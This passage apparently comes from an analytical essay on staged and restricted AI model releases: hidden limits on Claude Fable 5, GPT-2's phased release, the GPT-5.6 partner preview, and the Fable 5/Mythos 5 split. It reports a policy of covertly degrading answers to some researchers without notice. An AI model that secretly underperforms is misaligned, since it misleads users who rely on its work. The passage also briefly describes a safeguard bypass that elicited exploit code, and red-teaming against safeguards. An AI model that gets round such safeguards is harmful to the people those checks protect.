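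Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice, like those about cybersecurity. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so making it robust takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and ship it sooner, with few false alarms. The company called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

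By this account, Anthropic chose the hidden limits to save time, not to settle a dispute between reviewers. No published evidence shows that its staff disagreed about them. The closest thing to a recorded internal objection came from the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early versions of the limits made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, in a way that resembled distress. In interviews where Anthropic described the limits, the model raised several concerns, and the company says it resolved the main ones before launch. The model also preferred the visible version, though it still had some concerns.

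Almost none of the critics found the hidden limits acceptable. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether but welcomed the change to a visible one. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, and asked why it hadn't used one here. So critics who wanted full help and critics who would accept an open refusal both ranked the hidden limits last. But these critics chose to complain in public. Anthropic evidently found the policy acceptable at launch, and other well-known users praised Fable 5 without mentioning it.

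Whether the hidden limits were riskier than both alternatives depends on which harm one counts. A rival developer would probably have got less useful help than from an unrestricted model but more than from an open refusal, which puts the policy in the middle. For someone whose harmless request set off the limits by mistake, the policy was probably the worst of the three options, because that person may build on a weakened answer for days without knowing it. A notice would have let them rephrase the request or try another tool.

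The visible limits wrongly affect more harmless requests, so they aren't necessarily better. Suppose they affect 20 harmless requests in 100,000 and the hidden limits affect 1. The hidden limits then do more harm in total only if each of their mistakes is more than 20 times as harmful to the user. That is plausible if a user loses a few minutes to a notice and a day or more to a concealed error. Concealment also affects people whose requests never trigger the limits, because any AI researcher who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether it was deliberate. The estimate of 0.03% of traffic leaves out this loss of trust. Lambert praised the quick reversal but said it didn't fully repair the damage.

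### GPT-2 in stages

The best-known early example of a staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI feared that people would use it maliciously, so it withheld the full model and gave a few news outlets a limited demonstration. It then published larger and larger versions, ending with the full model in November.

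Many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. One AI publication printed an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Miles Brundage, who was closely involved in the discussions and later led the company's policy research, defended the staged release and recalled that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution. This dispute was between the company and outsiders, and these accounts don't show a split among OpenAI's own reviewers.

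When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The earlier stages therefore influenced the final decision by giving the company a reason to go ahead. But OpenAI could neither monitor nor recall the copies that people had downloaded.

People still draw opposite conclusions from GPT-2's staged release. In a 2025 post on its approach to safety, OpenAI described its treatment of the model as "outsized caution" and linked it to an old belief that very powerful AI would arrive in a sudden jump. Brundage replied that this belief had played no part, and that OpenAI had released GPT-2 step by step and shared lessons at each stage, just as it now recommends. He worried that the company was shifting the burden of proof onto anyone who wants to delay a release.

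The absence of misuse can't settle this disagreement, because it would be likely whether GPT-2 was harmless from the start or the delay gave people time to prepare for it. Either way, the staged release was less risky than publishing everything in February, but researchers had to wait nine months for a model that turned out to be fairly weak.

### A preview of GPT-5.6 for approved partners

In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model's abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos.

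OpenAI agreed with reservations. In a memo to employees, Altman called the arrangement "not our preferred long term model". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such restrictions keep the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems, but it accepted the preview as the best route to a wider release within weeks.

In the same announcement, OpenAI also gave its own reason for going slowly. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model fell below its highest risk level for cybersecurity. But it acknowledged that tests can't cover every way of using a model, and cited this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. So the government requested the preview, but it was also at least partly OpenAI's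 own policy. The known disagreement between the two was over whether such previews should become normal, not whether this model was safe.

OpenAI said the preview would test both whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work. Vetted partners could reveal little about misuse, so OpenAI had outside experts keep attacking the model during the preview.

OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. That was close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had predicted before the preview started. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, citing Axios, reports that the US Department of Commerce had approved the release after further government testing. The preview may have confirmed what OpenAI expected, or it may have been too short to overturn the plan. OpenAI did not announce beforehand what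 result would have postponed the release, so the timing alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Much of the testing seems to have been over by the time the preview began. On the first day of the preview, OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attacks against its safeguards. IT Brief UK gives about the same figure for all such testing before the general release. The extra fortnight may have been more useful to government testers, who were checking the model for themselves, than to OpenAI.

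By the usual measure of exposure, the preview was safer than an immediate public release and riskier than waiting. OpenAI's complaint about defenders suggests that limiting access also did some harm, but the harm was small if the partners included the most important defenders and everyone else waited only 13 days.

### One model, two products

Anthropic took a different middle course by offering the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 has more safeguards, while Mythos 5 is less filtered but available only to people Anthropic has checked. This avoids the worst result of compromising on both exposure and safeguards, which is giving a less filtered model to people no one has checked.

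The safeguards measurably reduce Fable 5's performance. In a test of practical programming tasks, they switched from Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8, so it kept only about 30% of Mythos 5's advantage over Opus 4.8. In another programming test, it kept nearly all of that advantage, scoring 80.0% compared with 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. The loss therefore varies greatly with the kind of work, and it mostly affects people whose ordinary tasks resemble hacking.

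No disagreement among Anthropic's reviewers before the launch has become public. The dispute was with the government, after the launch. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model.

The government's order was itself a middle course, since it would have left the models available to Americans. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

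Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including rivals' products, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still added a filter to block the technique, even though the filter also stops harmless programming requests more often. The report also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the suspension may have been an overreaction, though this is the company's summary of the researchers' conclusions.

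On 26 June, the government let a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Fortune (2026)). Access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July. The government cleared Mythos 5 first even though it had weaker safeguards, apparently because so few people would use it. It seems to have trusted limits on who could use a model more than filters, at least until it had seen the new filter.

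The episode changed later decisions more clearly than the GPT-5.6 preview did. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how severe a bypass is. The draft scale rates a bypass by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. With such a scale, Anthropic and the government could at least have identified where they disagreed. In June they had no agreed measure, and the government acted on a bypass that the company considered nearly harmless.

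Anthropic kept the two-product arrangement when it released new versions of both models in November. Anthropic chose the arrangement itself, so it was somebody's first choice from the start. It is riskier than keeping the model restricted to a few defenders, because filters can fail, but much safer than giving everyone the unguarded version.
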